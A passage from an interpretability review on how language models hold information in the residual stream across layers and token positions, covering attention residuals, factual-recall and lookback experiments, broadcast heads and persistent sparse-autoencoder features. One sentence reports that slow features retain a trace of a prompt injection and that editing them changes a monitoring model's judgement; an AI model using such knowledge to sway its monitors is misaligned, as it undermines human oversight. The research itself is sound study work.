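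*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) suggests why a running total is hard to search. When layers of a small model attended to the totals at different depths, the largest attention weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers, because neighbouring totals share most of their content. When the layers attended to the separate changes made at each step, the largest weight stayed at about 0.6. The paper describes attending to totals as the original method, but Chen and colleagues' formula already attends to separate outputs.

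For large models, Chen and colleagues save memory by grouping the sublayers into about eight blocks and letting later layers select among the blocks' sums. A plain model would need about 1.25 times as much training computation to reach the same loss. In a 48-billion-parameter model, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of only 198 graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4, which is about 15 more correct answers. A mathematics score rose from 53.5 to 57.1. Scores on trivia and MMLU rose by only one or two points, and the score on the harder MMLU-Pro did not improve.

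Another group obtained similar results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block method lowered loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised the GSM8K score by 4.9 points.

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* lets different parts of the stream use outputs from different depths. In one-billion-parameter models, loss was 2.894 with a plain stream, 2.807 with hyper-connections, 2.759 with ordinary attention residuals (one selection of depths for the whole stream) and 2.754 with eight separate selections. Sixteen selections did worse than one, as Chen and colleagues also found. On a second text dataset, the version with one selection did worse than the plain stream, though those models also started from different initial settings. The advantage of looking up earlier outputs may therefore depend on the data and training details.

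### Better access or easier training?

If giving later layers better access to early outputs improves a model, the plain stream was probably a poor memory, but changes that improve access also affect how easily a network learns. Attention residuals evened out the training signal and stopped the outputs from growing steadily with depth. Hyper-connections were also meant to improve the flow of gradients. *Residual Matrix Transformers* reports that, when training begins, signals keep a more even size through most of the model's reading and writing operations.

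Some of the benefit of attention residuals could come from easier training rather than from new access to what early layers wrote. Dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l also improved language models, even though it only limits the growth of the stream and gives later layers no new access.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In matrix models, enlarging the store kept lowering the loss even though the layers' computations stayed the same. Scores often rose more on multi-step problems than on trivia, as would be expected if late layers could make better use of intermediate results. But a model that learns better in general might show the same pattern if harder tasks had more room for improvement.

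*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* also added depth look-up to an eight-billion-parameter model already trained with a plain stream. The conversion initially left the model's behaviour unchanged, but after further training the model scored 3.2 points higher on GSM8K than a control trained on the same schedule. The benefit therefore does not depend on easier early training, though look-up could still have helped the later training.

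Attention residuals also allow a more direct test, because the model stores each output separately. For just one late layer, researchers could replace an early output with its counterpart from a run that had a different intermediate result. If the answer changed to match the replacement, that layer would be using the early output as a memory. Swapping an unrelated output in the same way would control for the disturbance caused by the swap itself.

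A plain model trained with 25% more computation matches the loss of a model that can look up earlier blocks. So even if all of the gain from lookup came from better access, the plain stream would not be a very poor memory, because ordinary layers can largely make up for whatever is hard to retrieve from the sum.

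## Is the memory held across layers or across token positions?

The storage discussed so far takes place at one token, where one layer writes a result and a later layer reads it. Attention also lets a later token read a result from the residual stream of the token where it was first computed. If models mostly work this way, the stream at the current token may need to hold very little, and experiments that look only at that stream will miss most of the memory.

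### What a later token can read

Let x_{l,s} be the stream at token s when it enters the attention sublayer of layer l. At token t, a head in that layer writes

$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_{l,s}),$$

where α_ts is the weight the head gives to token s, and the matrix W_OV turns what the head reads at one token into what it writes at another. The head therefore reads every earlier stream at its own depth. If layer 10 writes a feature at token s and layer 30 erases it, later tokens can fetch that feature only in layers 11 to 30.

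The failures on two-hop questions showed that a later token cannot use a result in layers before the one that produced it. The formula also requires that the information still be in the earlier token's stream at the layer that reads it. Storage across tokens therefore also depends on the information persisting across layers in the earlier token's stream.

### Where "basketball" waits

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* gives an idealised account of how a model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". An attention head first copies information about "Michael" to the token "Jordan". MLPs at "Jordan" combine the two names into a feature for the person, which triggers other features at the same token, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another head then carries the relevant fact to the last token, where the model predicts "basketball".

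In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how early Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B finish the work they do at the name in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the residual stream at the name after a given layer into every later layer at the same position, so that later processing there had no effect. For most facts, the models still gave the right answer when the stream was frozen from an early or middle layer onward.

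Freezing the stream also guarantees that the fact stays available, so this experiment does not show how well an ordinary stream would preserve it. Hochman and colleagues got more evidence on this from a second procedure, which looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name. They passed the output of each chosen layer straight to the next chosen layer and filled the layers in between with activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. In their worked example, layer 8 could use layer 4's output without layers 5 to 7. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. A later layer can therefore read an earlier layer's output directly, at least over short distances.

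In the standard account, MLPs look up the facts, but this may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs in models based on Qwen. Those contributions still come at the last token of the name, as in the standard account. When the relation comes after the name, as in the basketball prompt, earlier work cited by Hochman and colleagues found that models can also retrieve facts at the relation and at the last token of the prompt.

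Researchers can test when the last token retrieves the fact by blocking its attention to the name in some layers and not others. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) did this in GPT-2 and adapted the method to Mamba models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. In all of these models, blocking access to the name in layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. If the timing is the same in Llama and Qwen, the fact is complete at the name well before the last token retrieves it, and it has to stay in the name's residual stream until then.

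### Lookbacks

A model that lost a fact about Jordan could look it up again in its weights, but it can't recover the details of a story that way. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills the first container with beer, Carla fills the second with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains.

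The model first marks each character, object and drink as first or second of its kind. It then copies these marks to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the drink's token, next to the information the model may need later, which Prakash and colleagues call the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the last token once the question is known. An attention head there matches the pointer to the address and brings back the payload, a process the researchers call a lookback.

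The model needs two lookbacks to answer. The first uses "second character, second object" to retrieve "second drink", and the second uses "second drink" to retrieve "coffee". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the information was in these places:

| Layers | Tokens | What their streams hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects | Whether each is the first or second |
| 33–38 | Drinks | Which character and object go with the drink, and whether the drink is the first or second |
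| 34–52 | Last token | "Second drink" |
| After 56 | Last token | "Coffee" |

The main evidence comes from a second story in which Carla appears first and her drink is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's stream from that story into the original, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the stream already contained the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is neither story's answer but is the first drink in the original. A pointer to the first drink, copied from the second story, would produce that answer. The result is hard to explain unless the last token's stream held a pointer at those layers and the drinks were still at their own tokens.

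Another swap changed the addresses and payloads. The researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences, then gave each drink's token the residual stream from the same drink in the reversed version. This changed only the information about order, yet in layers 33 to 38 the model switched from one drink to the other.

A third experiment found the information split between two sets of tokens. Some stories state whether one character can see what the other does. Replacing the residual streams of that sentence with those from a story where the character could see changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the streams of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced together. A lookback would produce this result, because changing only the pointer or only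 the address leaves the two mismatched.

These tests used 80 stories from a fixed template, and the model had answered the questions about all of them correctly, so they show that one method works but not how often models use it. The researchers' explanation for the method applies more widely. A model processes the story before the question appears, so leaving labelled information where it arose is more efficient than carrying every possible answer forward. The same reasoning would explain why a model looks up Jordan's sport at his name.

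### Heads that relay the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the workspace layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearby tokens often share the top word in the Jacobian lens readout, and that they do so more often than when the positions are shuffled. This repetition alone does not show that the model carried the word from one position to the next, since it could have computed the word separately at each position from the same earlier text.

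To find heads that might pass on lens vectors, the Anthropic researchers scored each head's W_OV matrix on how strongly it amplifies these vectors, compared with random directions, and on whether its output for a lens vector is closer to that vector than to other lens vectors. A head that turned "France" into "China" would do well on the first test and badly on the second. They ranked the heads on each test, used the worse of each head's two ranks as its score, and selected the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers. These "broadcast heads" did much better on both tests than heads selected in the same way for rotated lens vectors or for the output directions of MLP neurons. Most were in the first half of the workspace layers.

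Removing these heads disrupted the J-space much more than it disrupted the output. The control removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |

The researchers also repeated the implanted-thought test, in which the model reports a concept that they added over the tokens of the user's message. Removing the broadcast heads cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not lower it. Some heads have to carry the concept from the tokens where it is added to the tokens where the model reports it, and the result shows that a small group does most of the carrying. The researchers chose these heads by their weights, not by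 their effect on this test.

The random heads used as a control may write less to the stream than the broadcast heads do, so removing them may be a smaller change. Matching the heads by the length of their output vectors would settle this. The relay also cannot explain all of the J-space at each token. Two-thirds of the top words in the readout remained even at the worst-affected layers, so much of the J-space must come from other heads or from computation at that token.

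### How long features last across tokens

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a feature persists through later layers unless something cancels it. But it doesn't carry over automatically to the next token, whose stream starts from a new embedding. A feature that lasts for 50 tokens must enter each of those streams separately.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long this lasts in one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. If p_t is the stream's projection onto a feature's direction at token t, and p̄ is its average over all tokens, the persistence after τ tokens is

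$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{active at } t\,] - \bar p}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_t \mid \text{active at } t\,] - \bar p}.$$

Suppose a feature's projection averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active and 3 ten tokens later. Its persistence is then 0.5, because half of the rise above the overall average remains. Persistence fell more slowly in ordinary documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents, so some of the persistence depends on the document as a whole and not just on the current sentence.

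Luo and colleagues then built a sparse autoencoder that learns a timescale for each feature. It keeps a running strength h_t, which it updates from the feature's activation a_t at each token:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\,a_t.$$

With λ = 0.9, a single activation loses half its effect in about 7 tokens, and with λ = 0.99 in about 69. The learned timescales were short for most features and long for a few. The slowest features predicted the current subject of a text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. In another test, slow features kept a trace of a prompt injection (an instruction planted in text the model reads) over long contexts, and changing them altered a monitoring model's judgement.

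The running strength is part of the autoencoder, and the transformer has no equivalent. Attention heads could keep copying a slow feature forward, or the model could infer it again at each token from the same earlier words, and λ would be the same in both cases.

A preliminary experiment suggests that slow-changing context takes up few dimensions. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, about 31 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions accounted for roughly 80% of the persistence above that of random directions. Shuffling the tokens within each document almost eliminated this excess persistence. The slow directions mostly tracked the type of web page, such as its register or formatting, and there is no evidence yet that they hold values the model is reasoning with. Removing them almost eliminated persistence in directions fitted on separate documents, but so did removing the 31 directions with the highest variance,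 which overlap little with the slow ones. The slow directions are therefore not a self-contained store. The experiment covers only one layer, one model and one collection of web text.

### Telling the two kinds of storage apart

Two interventions could show whether, at a given layer, an item is still held only at an earlier token or has been copied to the current one. The first blocks attention from the current token to the earlier token from that layer onward. The second replaces the current token's residual stream at that layer with the stream from a run with a different item. Blocking attention should disrupt the model's use of the item only before the item has been copied, while replacing the stream should change which item the model uses only afterward.

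| Depth of the intervention | Block attention to the earlier token | Replace the current stream |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fetch | The answer is lost | The original item can still be fetched |
| After the fetch | The answer survives | The answer follows the replacement |

Pointers complicate the second test, because replacing the current stream also replaces the pointer. If both runs had used the same two drinks in a different order, a wrong answer could have meant either a changed pointer or a changed item. Prakash and colleagues avoided this by using new drinks in the second story, so that a changed pointer and a changed item led to different words. Blocking is also complicated, because tokens in between may already have copied the item, in which case researchers have to block those as well.

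There is some evidence that items stay at the token positions where they arrived. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) disrupted attention to one position at a time while GPT-2 Small recalled a list. This worsened recall only for the item at that position and its immediate neighbours, except that disrupting attention to the first token worsened recall of the whole list. The first token is the attention sink, which fits the idea that a constant can help a memory work without being one of its contents.

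### Which tasks need which

A value has to stay in the current token's residual stream if it depends on that token and later layers need it in the same forward pass, because earlier positions can't see the current token. Few of the results described so far clearly meet this condition. In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the Anthropic researchers read 21 and 42 at the final token, but the text up to the closing bracket already determines 21. The model could have computed 21 at the bracket and copied it to the final token through attention. Blocking attention from the final token to the bracket would show whether it did.

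Details of a story and facts about a person named earlier can stay at their own tokens until the model needs them, but the later they reach the last token, the fewer layers remain to process them there. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, "coffee" reached the last token with only about 24 layers left, which limits what the model could still work out from it before answering.

Carrying information across a gap in the text may also depend on the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues describe a preliminary test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". The number of words in between varies. Ablating the J-space made Claude worse at completing sequences with longer gaps, but not those where the two words were adjacent. The test does not show whether the ablation damaged what the model had stored at "violin", what it retrieved later,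 or the retrieval mechanism.

The term "working memory" may fit the current token's residual stream and the earlier tokens' streams together better than it fits either alone. Oberauer defines working memory as a system that keeps what the current task needs available for processing. The earlier streams hold far more than the task needs, and new text does not overwrite them. The current stream has limited capacity and its contents change with the task, but it can draw on the earlier streams for anything it does not hold. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points to a similar arrangement in some theories of human memory, in which temporary changes to synapses hold items without sustained neural activity until a cue reactivates them.

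A researcher who looked only at the last token's stream in layer 45 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct would find "second drink" and might conclude that the model no longer represented the coffee.
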